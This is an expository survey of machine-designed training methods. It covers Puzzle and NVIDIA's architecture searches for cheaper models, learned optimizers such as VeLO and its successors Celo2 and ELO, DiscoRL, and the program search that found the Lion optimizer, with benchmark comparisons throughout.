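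At 3 billion weights, squared ReLU beat the baseline by 0.9 points. However, all seven promising changes that finished training at that size beat the baseline, and squared ReLU had the smallest lead. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could explain part of every gain. Squared ReLU is simpler than SwiGLU and at least competitive with it, but this test showed no sign of Primer's twofold saving.

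### Puzzle: searching after training

A trained transformer has a uniform structure, although some of its layers contribute much less than others. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, used search to decide where to cut. They worked at NVIDIA and started with Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights. The method has four stages:

1. Train cheaper replacements for the modules in each layer to imitate the originals. An attention module can store fewer keys and values, become a single matrix or disappear. A feed-forward module can shrink to as little as 10% of its width or disappear.
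2. Put one replacement at a time into the original model and measure how much it changes the results.
3. Use a mathematical solver to choose one option for each layer.
4. Train the assembled model to imitate the original, so that its new parts learn to work together.

In simplified notation, the solver does the following:

choose an option oᵢ for every layer i to minimize Σᵢ dᵢ(oᵢ), subject to Σᵢ cᵢ(oᵢ) ≤ C

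dᵢ is the damage that an option does on its own, cᵢ is its cost in time or memory, and C is the budget. Suppose a cheaper attention module would save 3 milliseconds in either of two layers, with a damage of 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the model has to become 3 milliseconds faster, the solver changes the second layer.

Llama has 80 layers, each with six options for attention and nine for the feed-forward module, which gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models. Because the damage estimates for individual layers can be added together, at most 4,320 estimates are enough to rank all these models at least approximately. The team reduced the amount of training further by training the attention and feed-forward replacements separately, which takes at most 15 modules per layer instead of 54.

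The resulting model had 51 billion weights, processed 2.17 times as many tokens per second as the original, and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. It also fitted on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The process used at most 45 billion tokens of training text, compared with 15 trillion for the original.

Search suits this task much better than it suits inventing an architecture. Engineers can measure speed and memory use directly on the chip that will run the model. They can also test quality quickly by comparing each replacement with the original model, since a good one should give nearly the same output, without training each candidate from scratch. The last stage recovers some of the lost quality, so the search only has to find a good combination, not the best one. Choosing by hand would be tedious because it involves hundreds of small decisions that change with the chip and the length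 of the texts. The goal is modest, however, since the search only looks for a more efficient way to do what the original can already do.

### Newer searches for cheaper models

Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues at NVIDIA applied Puzzle to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward module contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from later layers. They also restricted 8 of the 18 attention layers that covered the whole text to the latest 8,192 tokens, which cut the memory needed for stored keys and values by 40%.

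The engineers wanted throughput gains of 1.6 times on long texts and 1.2 times on short ones, and used the search to find the least harmful way to reach them. On eight H100s, the new model achieved gains of 1.63 and 1.22 times. On a single H100 the gains were larger, at 2.82 and 2.44 times, because the original model left so little memory free that it could often serve only one request at a time. But models also differ in how many tokens they write before answering, and once the team accounted for this, the gain per request was at most 1.29 times.

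The new model's average accuracy was between 100.8% and 108.2% of the original's, depending on how much reasoning the user asked for. After the search, the team trained the new model on 84 billion tokens of the original's answers and then with reinforcement learning. The original had no such extra training, which may have made up for accuracy lost to the cuts.

The usual damage score was also an imperfect proxy because it measures changes in next-token prediction. That prediction depends mainly on nearby text, so the score can miss the harm from attention changes that hide distant text. The team therefore scored those changes on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents.

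Other searches create hybrid models by replacing some attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of every earlier key and value. NVIDIA developed Jet-Nemotron using what it calls "post neural architecture search". *LLMForge* (2026) describes Jet-Nemotron's new component, JetBlock, as linear attention combined with gating and convolutions whose filters depend on the input. *DASH* (2026) presents a gradient-descent search for hybrid models that takes minutes on one GPU.

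Which layers to replace depends on the task. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) reports separate searches for 18 tasks, with three language models and three kinds of linear attention. In 132 of the 162 combinations, the best hybrid matched or beat the original on its task. Each hybrid was selected for a single task, so these results do not show that one hybrid could replace the original on every task. More linear layers made the models faster but often less accurate.

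Search can also be used to design small models before their main training. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a hybrid model found by search scored at least 1.21 percentage points higher on commonsense reasoning than every baseline with about 500 million weights.

*Star Elastic* (2026) describes an NVIDIA method that makes the search part of training. A small network called a router learns which parts of a model to keep for each of several target sizes in a single run, whereas earlier methods trained several trimmed candidates before choosing one. The resulting versions share weights, so storing one model at 12, 23 and 30 billion weights takes 58.9 gigabytes, compared with 126.1 if each version is stored separately.

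NVIDIA used this method for a model it released in October 2026 for computers with 24 gigabytes of memory. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the search reduced a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion, and heavily rounding the weights then made it small enough to fit. The router is trained to minimize the difference between the smaller model's outputs and the original's, plus a penalty for missing the target size. Like DARTS, the method chooses an architecture by gradient descent, but it starts from a trained model.

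## Learned optimizers and VeLO

The architecture searches changed the network but not the optimizer. With a learned optimizer, people choose the network, and a second, much smaller network trains it. The largest attempt is VeLO, which Google released in 2022. Training VeLO itself took about 4,000 TPU-months, more than five times the chip time of Zoph and Le's first architecture search, although the two used different chips.

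### From a formula to a network

Gradient descent has one adjustable number, the learning rate, and AdamW has only a handful. A learned optimizer has many more, because a neural network computes the update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − U(gₜ, …; φ)

θₜ and gₜ are again the weights and the gradient, U is the optimizer network, and φ is its own weights. The dots stand for other inputs that might help, such as running averages of past gradients or the current loss. If U simply returns αgₜ, the result is ordinary gradient descent. Other values of φ give rules that nobody would think of writing down.

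Researchers experimented with learned update rules for simple networks as early as 1992. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, using an LSTM as the optimizer. They ran the same LSTM separately on every weight of the network being trained, so the optimizer could stay small and still train networks of any size. Most later designs keep this feature.

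### Why backpropagating through training is unstable

Meta-training is the search for good values of φ. It has two levels, like architecture search:

choose φ to minimize the average of L(θₙ, τ) over tasks τ, where θₙ is the weights that U(·; φ) reaches after n steps

A task τ is a network with a dataset and a loss function, and L is the loss after training on it. Testing one value of φ takes a whole training run, just as testing one architecture does. But φ consists of ordinary numbers, so L has a gradient with respect to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed that gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation with the chain rule. Here the calculation is the entire training run. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, a critical test of VeLO, write out the result, which in simplified form is:

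dL/dφ = Σₖ ∂L/∂θₙ · (∂θₙ/∂θₙ₋₁ · … · ∂θₖ₊₁/∂θₖ) · ∂θₖ/∂φ

The last factor is the direct effect of φ on the update at step k. The product in brackets carries that effect forward through the later steps. If there is only one weight and every factor in the product is 1.01, the effect grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. If every factor is 0.99, it shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size. The gradient therefore tends to explode or vanish, and a tiny change in φ can change the course of training.

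Evolution strategies avoid the long product. They add random noise to φ, train networks with the altered optimizers, and compare the final losses:

gradient ≈ (1/(2σ²P)) Σᵢ εᵢ · [L(φ + εᵢ) − L(φ − εᵢ)]

Each εᵢ is a random change of typical size σ. The program tries each change in both directions, and P is the number of these opposite pairs. The result estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of L near φ.

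Suppose φ is a single number and the final loss is φ² + 0.01 · sin(1000φ), a wide valley covered in tiny ripples. At φ = 0.5 the valley has a slope of 1, but the ripples are so steep that the exact gradient near that point swings between about −9 and 11. The ripples are also shallow, so they have little effect on the difference in loss between runs at φ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6. That difference is 0.20, give or take 0.02, and dividing it by the distance of 0.2 gives an estimated slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

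This robustness takes a lot of compute. Each pair takes two training runs and measures the slope in only one random direction, so a usable estimate needs a great many pairs.

### Inside VeLO

An optimizer runs at every training step on every weight, so each update has to take little compute. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) meets this constraint by splitting the optimizer into two levels.

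The lower level is a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. It runs once per weight, takes in running averages of that weight's gradient over several timescales, and outputs the change to make. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units, which runs once for each weight tensor (a block of weights such as one layer's matrix). It receives summary statistics of the tensor, recent changes in the loss, and the fraction of training completed. It then sets an overall step size and produces the tiny network's weights by blending ready-made sets from a bank. *Celo* (2025), a paper on one of VeLO's successors, gives the bank's size as 256 but reduces it to 32 for its own comparison. The copies of the LSTM also share a signal, so the updates to one layer can depend on the others.

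A model with 100 million weights may have only a few hundred tensors, which is why the upper level can be large. VeLO takes about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent, but applying the gradient usually takes far less time than computing it. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2% to the time of each training step for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, if the work were divided among the chips. In practice, the added time ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of training time, and VeLO needed about twice as much memory as Adam.

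No collection of training tasks existed, so the team wrote a program to generate them. It produced image classifiers, language models, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and small learned optimizers, with random sizes, datasets and activation functions. It then varied them, for example by rescaling weights or delaying gradients. The team designed the program to favour tasks that would run quickly, so nearly all of them were very small. A typical image classifier had at most four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units.

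Meta-training targeted the training loss at the end of each run. Earlier work had mostly used the average loss over the run, but targeting the final loss produced better-trained networks. Because a low loss midway through the run doesn't count towards this target, the loss may level off or even rise for a while, then drop steeply just before the end. The user must therefore specify the number of training steps in advance, which is the only setting VeLO requires.

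VeLO also learned, without being programmed to, to increase its step sizes quickly at the start of a run and shrink them at the end, as hand-written schedules do. More unusually, its step sizes for different tensors in the same network can differ by a factor of a million. The reason is hard to determine because VeLO's rule is spread over the weights of a neural network, unlike Lion's, which is a few lines of code.

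Meta-training used Adam, a hand-designed optimizer, to adjust VeLO's weights. It ran for about four weeks on up to 4,000 TPUs, many of them idle chips in Google data centres around the world. Researchers intervened throughout, raising the length of the practice runs from 20,000 steps to 200,000 when VeLO did badly on long ones and returning to an earlier checkpoint when meta-training began to diverge. Metz and colleagues call the procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they were able to run it only once.

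### How much faster than Adam?

To test VeLO, the team built VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. They trained each network with VeLO for 10,000 steps, then counted how many steps Adam, at its best learning rate, needed to reach the same loss. If Adam needed 40,000 steps, VeLO was 4 times faster. With one run per task and no tuning, VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, over 4 times faster on about half of them and over 16 times faster on 14%. It also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks.

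These speed-ups are measured in steps, so they leave out the extra time each VeLO step takes. The comparison also used Adam with a constant learning rate, while engineers normally lower the rate towards the end of a run to get a final improvement. VeLO does the equivalent automatically. Metz and colleagues repeated the comparison against the best of several baselines, including Adam with two kinds of falling learning rate. The results below appear to cover a wider set of 109 tasks, since they include failures that the original 83 did not.

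| Optimizer | Runs per task | Median speed-up in steps over Adam | Median speed-up in steps over the stronger baselines | Average steps relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 1.02 |
| NAdamW, ten preset settings | 10 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| NAdamW, 1,000 settings | 1,000 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

The median speed-up falls by a third against the stronger baselines but is still above 2, which is impressive for an optimizer that needs no tuning. The last column shows the average number of steps needed to reach a given loss, with Adam set to 1, and VeLO saves nothing by this measure. On at least 5% of the tasks, it did so badly that Adam could match it in about 300 steps, and these failures cancel out the savings on other tasks. VeLO struggled most on unusual tasks, such as training learned optimizers, so an ordinary user would see fewer failures.

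VeLO's lead was smaller on larger problems. The team compared it with 20 settings of Adam, this time with a proper learning-rate schedule, on six workloads from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. VeLO matched or beat the best setting on five of the six. The exception was a graph network that predicts the properties of molecules, where VeLO ranked near the middle of the 20. VeLO also fell behind on translation when the team tried 100 settings of Adam.

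### Where VeLO fails

Metz and colleagues were unusually open about the failures, most of which occur on tasks unlike those in meta-training.

VeLO's most serious problem is with large models. Above about 500 million weights, it fell behind tuned optimizers, and its performance sometimes got worse outright. Few of the meta-training tasks had even a twentieth of that number of weights. On vision transformers, VeLO kept up with a heavily tuned Adam at the smaller sizes but fell clearly behind at 650 million weights. A language model with 100 million weights diverged in many runs until the team added weight decay, which reintroduced a setting for the user to tune. With 8 billion weights, training was unstable even with weight decay, and VeLO did worse per step than an untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though each VeLO step used four times as much data.

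VeLO also does poorly on long runs. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps of VeLO beat 184,000 steps of the usual optimizer, but from 200,000 steps on, longer VeLO runs produced worse networks.

VeLO also did badly at reinforcement learning, which was not among its training tasks. In a standard test where a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to walk, VeLO got the robot walking with one training method, but much less well than Adam did. With another method, the robot learned only to stand still.

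VeLO had only ever started from random weights, and when it took over a network that Adam had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. This less prominent limitation matters a good deal for language models because fine-tuning starts with a model that has already been trained.

### The test at Edinburgh

Rezk and colleagues, mostly at the University of Edinburgh, independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. Three were variants of Adam, and two were versions of gradient descent with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients.

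The benchmark measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a target result on each workload. Rezk and colleagues set each target to the best result that any optimizer had after 75% of the allowed time. They ran VeLO twice, once declaring the number of steps that fit into the full time limit and once declaring 75% of that number. The table gives the minutes each optimizer took, with a dash where it did not reach the target within the time limit.

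| Target | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO (100%) | VeLO (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, training | 62 | 104 | – | 101 |
| MRI, training | 97 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, training | 806 | 1,181 | – | – |
| Molecules, training | 155 | – | 220 | – |
| Clicks, validation | 127 | 116 | – | – |
| MRI, validation | – | – | 95 | 99 |
| ImageNet, validation | – | 1,058 | 1,043 | 979 |
| Molecules, validation | – | – | 146 | 121 |

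Adam was the fastest on all four training targets. VeLO reached only one target with each declared number of training steps, and a different one each time. The declared number can therefore determine whether a run succeeds, which undermines the claim that VeLO has nothing to tune. However, any optimizer with a learning-rate schedule also needs this number, so VeLO is no worse than Adam in this respect.

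With a fixed number of steps instead of a time limit, no optimizer had the lowest training loss on every task. VeLO had the lowest on molecules, NAdam (another variant of Adam) on MRI scans, and NAdamW on clicks. On ImageNet, Adam and NAdamW tied at 0.047, while VeLO ended at 0.105.

VeLO did much better on validation data. It reached three of the four targets within the time limit, more than any other optimizer. With a step limit instead, it reached all four, and no hand-designed optimizer did. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was accidental, because several of these networks overfit and an optimizer that reduces the training loss less thoroughly then produces a better network. They may well be right, but users want networks that work on new data, and the paper's title and conclusions give this result little weight.

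The untuned baselines were also easy to beat. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy and NAdamW 71.5%, but a tuned run in the paper's appendix reached 77.4%. That run ended with the highest training loss of all, 0.554. On this workload, a low training loss, which VeLO learned to produce, is a poor indicator of the network's quality.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The two teams shared two workloads and got almost opposite results on both. On ResNet-50, Google found that VeLO matched the best Adam run's training loss but did worse on validation data, while the Edinburgh team found that its training loss was twice Adam's but its validation accuracy was better. On the molecules, Google found VeLO mediocre at reducing the training loss, while the Edinburgh team found that it did best with a fixed number of steps.

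Tuning probably explains much of this. Google's 20 Adam runs covered a range of weight decays. The Edinburgh team ran Adam only at a default setting without weight decay, which suits a comparison on training loss but harms validation performance. The teams also used different versions of the benchmark.

The headline figures differ for further reasons. VeLOdrome consists of small tasks that resemble VeLO's training tasks, and its speed-ups are measured against Adam with a constant learning rate. The Edinburgh tests used Adam with a learning rate that rose at first and then fell. Google also compared losses at the end of VeLO's run, when VeLO is at its best. The Edinburgh targets came from results at 75% of the time limit, about when the Adam variants had finished lowering their learning rates. When VeLO was set to run for the full time, it had not yet made its final drop by that point. This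 does not explain the whole result, because VeLO also missed three of the four training targets when it was set to finish at 75%.

Both sets of measurements can be correct. VeLO is a very good optimizer for small networks without tuning. For larger networks, it is roughly as good as untuned Adam with a sensible schedule, better on some and worse on others.

### Would use repay the cost?

Rezk and colleagues point out that a learned optimizer has to save enough compute on new tasks to make up for its meta-training. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. If VeLO cuts a one-hour run on one TPU to 15 minutes, as its best-known result suggests for about half the small tasks, it would have to be used for about 3.9 million such runs to save that much compute.

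The case is stronger if VeLO also saves people from tuning. Someone who would otherwise try 15 learning rates at an hour each saves at least 14 hours by running VeLO once, and about 210,000 such projects would save as much compute as training VeLO used. A widely used tool could conceivably reach that number. Many of the chips would otherwise have been idle, so training VeLO probably cost Google less than the number of TPU-months suggests.

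VeLO could have made up for the computing time used to train it far more quickly on large models. Halving a single training run of 8,000 TPU-months would have saved the 4,000 needed. But VeLO fails on such models, and *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) still describes the practical adoption of learned optimizers as limited. VeLO has very probably not saved as much computing time as its training used. It has been useful mainly to research, because it showed later groups what works and which problems remained.

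### Cheaper successors

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that meta-training VeLO took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. This figure probably counts the chips' full capacity, because Metz and colleagues report that the TPUs' main arithmetic units were less than 10% utilized. By either measure, later groups have meta-trained learned optimizers with a tiny fraction of that compute.

One of the first was μLO (2024), by Benjamin Thérien and colleagues. It adjusts step sizes to the width of the network according to a known mathematical rule, so that an optimizer meta-trained on narrow networks also works on wide ones. Celo, which followed in 2025, was meta-trained for 24 GPU-hours. Moudgil and colleagues compared it with 15 hand-designed and four learned optimizers on 17 kinds of task outside its training. It still did not generalize to large models, which they attribute to its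 learning a step-size schedule along with the update rule.

Celo2 took just 4.5 GPU-hours to train. Its training tasks used four sets of 8×8-pixel images and a network with one hidden layer. Part of the reduction in compute comes from persistent evolution strategies, a 2021 method that adjusts φ after every 50 steps instead of waiting for the run to finish. Short segments would normally favour optimizers that make quick early gains and do badly later. The method corrects for this by keeping a running total of the noise added since the start of the run, so that it accounts for the effect of early changes on later losses.

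Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its practice networks. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 beat both AdamW and VeLO. On a vision transformer, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. On Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at low scores.

Celo2 achieved this partly by learning less. The user again chooses the learning rate and its schedule, which VeLO had handled automatically. A fixed formula scales every update to a standard size, and this alone lowered the loss of a small language model from 3.96 to 3.81. Celo2 also borrows the central idea of Muon, a hand-designed rival to AdamW. Muon orthogonalizes each update, evening out the matrix of changes so that a few directions don't dominate. Celo2 uses AdamW itself for some of the weights.

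One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of its learned network instead of a running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million weights, this version reached a loss of 3.3559 and Muon reached 3.3564. The gap is far too small to matter, so the learned network added almost nothing in this test. The standard version of Celo2 was slightly worse than Muon, with a loss of 3.368.

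Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the meta-training rather than the optimizer. They noticed that practice runs always started from random weights, so the optimizer was trained mostly on the easy early steps and little on the later ones, where errors build up. Their method, ELO, saves the point where a practice run had its lowest loss and starts 80% of new runs from there. To keep this stable, the learned optimizer first imitates a hand-designed one and gradually takes over. Meta-training takes less than seven hours on one Nvidia H100. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet.

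| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The simple optimizer gained the most, which suggests that poor meta-training had held back the earlier designs. Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was ahead again at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than the best hand-designed ones, a weakness VeLO also had. Celo2, the leading learned optimizer of mid-2026, worked best when it was first trained to imitate Muon, a human design.

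*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reports progress on the length of runs a learned optimizer can handle. Its optimizer was trained on runs of 160 steps and then used to train language models for 100,000 steps. It also beat Adam on a small vision transformer. The paper mainly compares it with Adam and two forms of gradient descent, so it is unclear how it would perform against Muon.

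### DiscoRL

Machine-designed training methods have since had a clearer success in reinforcement learning, where VeLO did badly. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a machine-found rule for training agents, in *Nature*. An agent that plays a game gets rewards but no right answers, so it needs a rule for working out from its experience what to do differently. People normally write that rule. In DiscoRL, a neural network takes in what the agent did and what followed, and produces targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. A conventional optimizer, the part VeLO replaces, then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

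The team meta-trained this network on a population of agents in many environments. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also beat several leading hand-designed algorithms on unseen benchmarks, which is better evidence because the discovery process had used the Atari games.

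## Program search for optimizers and Lion

Unlike VeLO, an optimizer found by program search is a short piece of code that people can study, shorten and copy into their own software. Google researchers used this method to find Lion, which they published in 2023. Independent groups have since compared Lion with the best hand-designed optimizers, including Muon.

### Earlier searches over formulas and code

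Neural Optimizer Search (2017), by Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph and two colleagues, used reinforcement learning to search for update rules, as the first architecture searches had done for architectures. Each candidate was a formula represented as a tree. The leaves were quantities from a fixed list, such as the gradient and its running average, and the branches were mathematical operations. In this form, the core of Adam is the running average of gradients divided by the square root of the running average of squared gradients.

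To keep the search manageable, the researchers had to limit the size of the trees and fix the list of leaves, so the search could not change how an optimizer keeps its running averages. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), who introduced Lion in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, consider this a serious restriction because Lion depends on an unusual way of keeping them. They also tested two optimizers from the 2017 search, PowerSign and AddSign, with the learning rate and weight decay tuned for each. Both trained a small vision transformer to 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while AdamW reached 78.9%.

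AutoML-Zero (2020), by Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le, tried to evolve programs for every part of a machine-learning method, not only the optimizer, and scored them on toy problems. Real, Liang and Le then worked on the Lion project, which also evolved code but searched only for an optimizer and aimed for one that would work on the largest models.

### What the search could write

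Every candidate in the Lion search is a function that runs once per training step. It takes the weights, the current gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, which start at zero and carry information between steps. It returns the weight update and new values for the two variables. AdamW also stores two variables, m and v, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW.

The function is a list of statements, each of which applies one of about 45 mathematical functions to variables or constants and stores the result. One of these functions, interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)x + ay, mixes two values, so AdamW's running average of gradients takes a single statement, interp(g, m, 0.9). All of AdamW takes nine statements, without the corrections for its averages starting at zero. The team also tried loops, conditions and newly defined functions, but these did not improve the results.

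Chen and colleagues estimate the number of possible programs, leaving out the choice of constants, as

F^L × V^(A·L)

where F is the number of functions, L is the number of statements, V is the number of variables and A is the average number of inputs per statement. With 45 functions, five variables and two inputs per statement, there are about 3 × 10³⁰ programs of ten statements.

Good programs are extremely rare in the search space. The team scored more than 2 million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still significantly worse than AdamW. In the architecture searches, by contrast, people had designed the space so well that random designs came close to the best ones. The result of a program search depends almost entirely on the search strategy and the starting point.

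### Evolving an optimizer from AdamW

The search used regularized evolution, the method that produced AmoebaNet, on a population of 1,000 programs that all started as copies of AdamW. In each round, it copied the better of two randomly drawn programs and changed the copy by inserting a random statement, deleting one or altering one input of a statement.

Before training a network with a new program, the software checked the code without running it. If the code contained an error, the software tried another change. If an equivalent program already had a score, the software reused it. To detect equivalent programs, it followed each variable through the code and gave every distinct calculation its own fingerprint. Two programs had the same fingerprint if they differed only in the names of their variables or in a statement that had no effect on the result. By the end of a search, about 89% of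 new programs matched an earlier one, which reduced the computation needed for the search roughly tenfold.

The same check showed that about 70% of the statements in late programs did nothing. The search kept them because each change affected only one statement, and some improvements needed several new statements together. A statement that did nothing at first could become useful after a later change.

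The proxy tasks were tiny. One was to train a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. Another was to train a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens. A trial took less than 20 minutes on one TPU. Each search ran on 100 TPUs for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but needed to train networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

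Results varied a lot between runs, so the team ran five searches and then started another round from the best program. This took about 3,000 TPU-days in total. AmoebaNet's search took a similar number of GPU-days, and VeLO's meta-training took about 40 times as many TPU-days, though on different chips.

Chen and colleagues gave two simpler methods four times as much compute as the evolutionary search. One sampled random programs, and the other could change only the constants in AdamW. Evolution clearly beat both on the proxy task. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that the search did more than tune AdamW.

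### Overfitting to the proxy tasks

The target tasks were more than 10,000 times as large as the proxies and could take days on 512 newer TPUs. To test whether the discoveries would carry over, the team also scored the programs on a task about 500 times as large as the proxy. At first, both scores improved. Later, the proxy score kept rising while the score on the larger task fell. The search had begun to favour optimizers that exploited peculiarities of the small task, much as a network can memorize its training examples.

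In one search, the score on the larger task peaked after about 15% of the run and got worse after that. In another, it peaked after about 90%, at a better level. Over 50 searches, about half started to overfit early, and those that started late tended to find better optimizers. Searching for longer on the same proxy therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and researchers cannot tell from the proxy score alone when to stop.

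The team dealt with this by testing the most promising programs on increasingly large tasks. A program that did well on the proxy moved on to a task ten times as large. If it beat the baseline there, it moved on to one 100 times as large as the proxy, and so on. This works only if at least one of the programs also does well on the larger tasks.

Searches that used less training data in the proxy were more likely to find programs with better regularization. Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW. One had the central feature of AdaGrad, an optimizer from 2011, and another resembled AdaBelief, from 2020.

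### How people turned the program into Lion

The program that came through the tests had 21 statements. Software removed those that had no effect, which left 12, and people then reduced these to six:

| What the program did | What people did with it |
|---|---|
| limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine | removed both steps, since results were no worse without them |
| divided an average c by √(c²) | replaced the division with sign(c), which is 1 or −1 |
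| updated its stored average in two stages | merged them into one |
| stored the hyperbolic cosine of the update | removed it, since the next step overwrote it unused |

The third simplification uses algebra to rewrite the update of the stored average m. With rounded constants, the program first computed c = 0.1g + 0.9m, where g is the gradient, and then set the new m to −0.1g + 1.1c. Substituting c gives 0.01g + 0.99m, an ordinary running average with a constant of 0.99. Lion's default of 0.99 is partly a human choice, because the program's second constant was actually 1.109. Without rounding, the running average's constant would be about 0.998, and the average would reach back more than five times as far.

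In the notation used for AdamW, with gₜ for the gradient and αₜ for the learning rate at step t, Lion computes:

- cₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, a mixture of the stored average and the new gradient, with β₁ by default 0.9.
- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ(sign(cₜ) + λθₜ₋₁), the new weight.
- mₜ = β₂mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ, the new stored average, with β₂ by default 0.99.

Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.2 and a stored average of −0.01. Then c = 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.011. The sign is positive, so apart from weight decay, the weight goes down by exactly the learning rate. The new stored average is 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 0.2 = −0.0079.

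The updated stored average is still negative, so the weight would have moved the other way if Lion had used that average's sign. Lion has two constants so that the latest gradient can influence the direction more than the memory. It makes up a tenth of the mixture that sets the direction, but only a hundredth of the stored average, which reaches back roughly 100 steps. When Chen and colleagues used a single constant for both, either 0.9 or 0.99, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

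Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step, whereas AdamW's steps are usually smaller. Lion therefore needs a lower learning rate, often about a tenth of AdamW's. Its weight decay has to be higher by about the same factor, because the product of the two determines how fast the weights shrink.

The parts of Lion already existed. Optimizers used the sign of the gradient as early as 1993, and signSGD, a hand-designed optimizer from 2018, comes closest to Lion. NAdam already mixed the new gradient into the average. The search contributed the combination of these parts and the two separate constants.

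A much smaller search later produced an optimizer that, like Lion, uses a sign operation. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved combinations of seven standard update terms for 13 hours on a single GPU. The best optimizer added 0.73 times the sign of the gradient to 3.63 times Adam's update, and it beat Adam on three small image datasets. Part of its advantage may come from its learning-rate schedule, which the search also selected. Marfinetz ran the search only once and did not compare the result with Lion.

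### What Lion achieved at Google

The table compares Lion with the optimizer Google would otherwise have used. This was usually AdamW, but it was Adafactor for the image–text model and the language model.

| Test | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer (%) | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| The same, with strongly distorted training images (%) | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | 76.34 | 76.45 |
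| ImageNet accuracy, image–text model without training on ImageNet labels (%) | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Image generation, distance from real images (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, 21 language-understanding tasks (%) | 61.3 | 61.7 |

Lion's gains were largest for vision transformers and for models that combine images and text. The image–text model beat the previous best result of its kind by 2 percentage points. In image generation, AdamW needed 2.3 times as many steps as Lion to reach the same quality. For ResNet-50, the choice of optimizer hardly mattered.

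Lion's best-known speed-up is a fivefold reduction in compute when pretraining on JFT, Google's internal collection of photographs. This figure compares a vision transformer trained with Lion to one about twice as large trained with AdamW. When both optimizers trained the same network, the speed-up was smaller but still large. Lion reached 87.32% accuracy on ImageNet after 518,000 steps, about half the 1,036,000 steps AdamW took to reach 87.29%.

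Lion also saves memory, since it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. Training one vision transformer took at least 16 TPUs with AdamW but 8 with Lion. Because Lion's formula is simple, training also ran 2% to 15% more steps per second. Google used Lion to train the model that predicts whether people will click on its search advertisements, but Chen and colleagues do not report how much it helped.

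Lion's results on language depended on the dataset. On PG-19, a collection of books, Lion trained a model with 336 million weights 1.5 times as fast as AdamW did, and one with 731 million weights twice as fast. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, much closer to what companies use, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor throughout training. The Lion models did slightly better on benchmark tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity more reliable.

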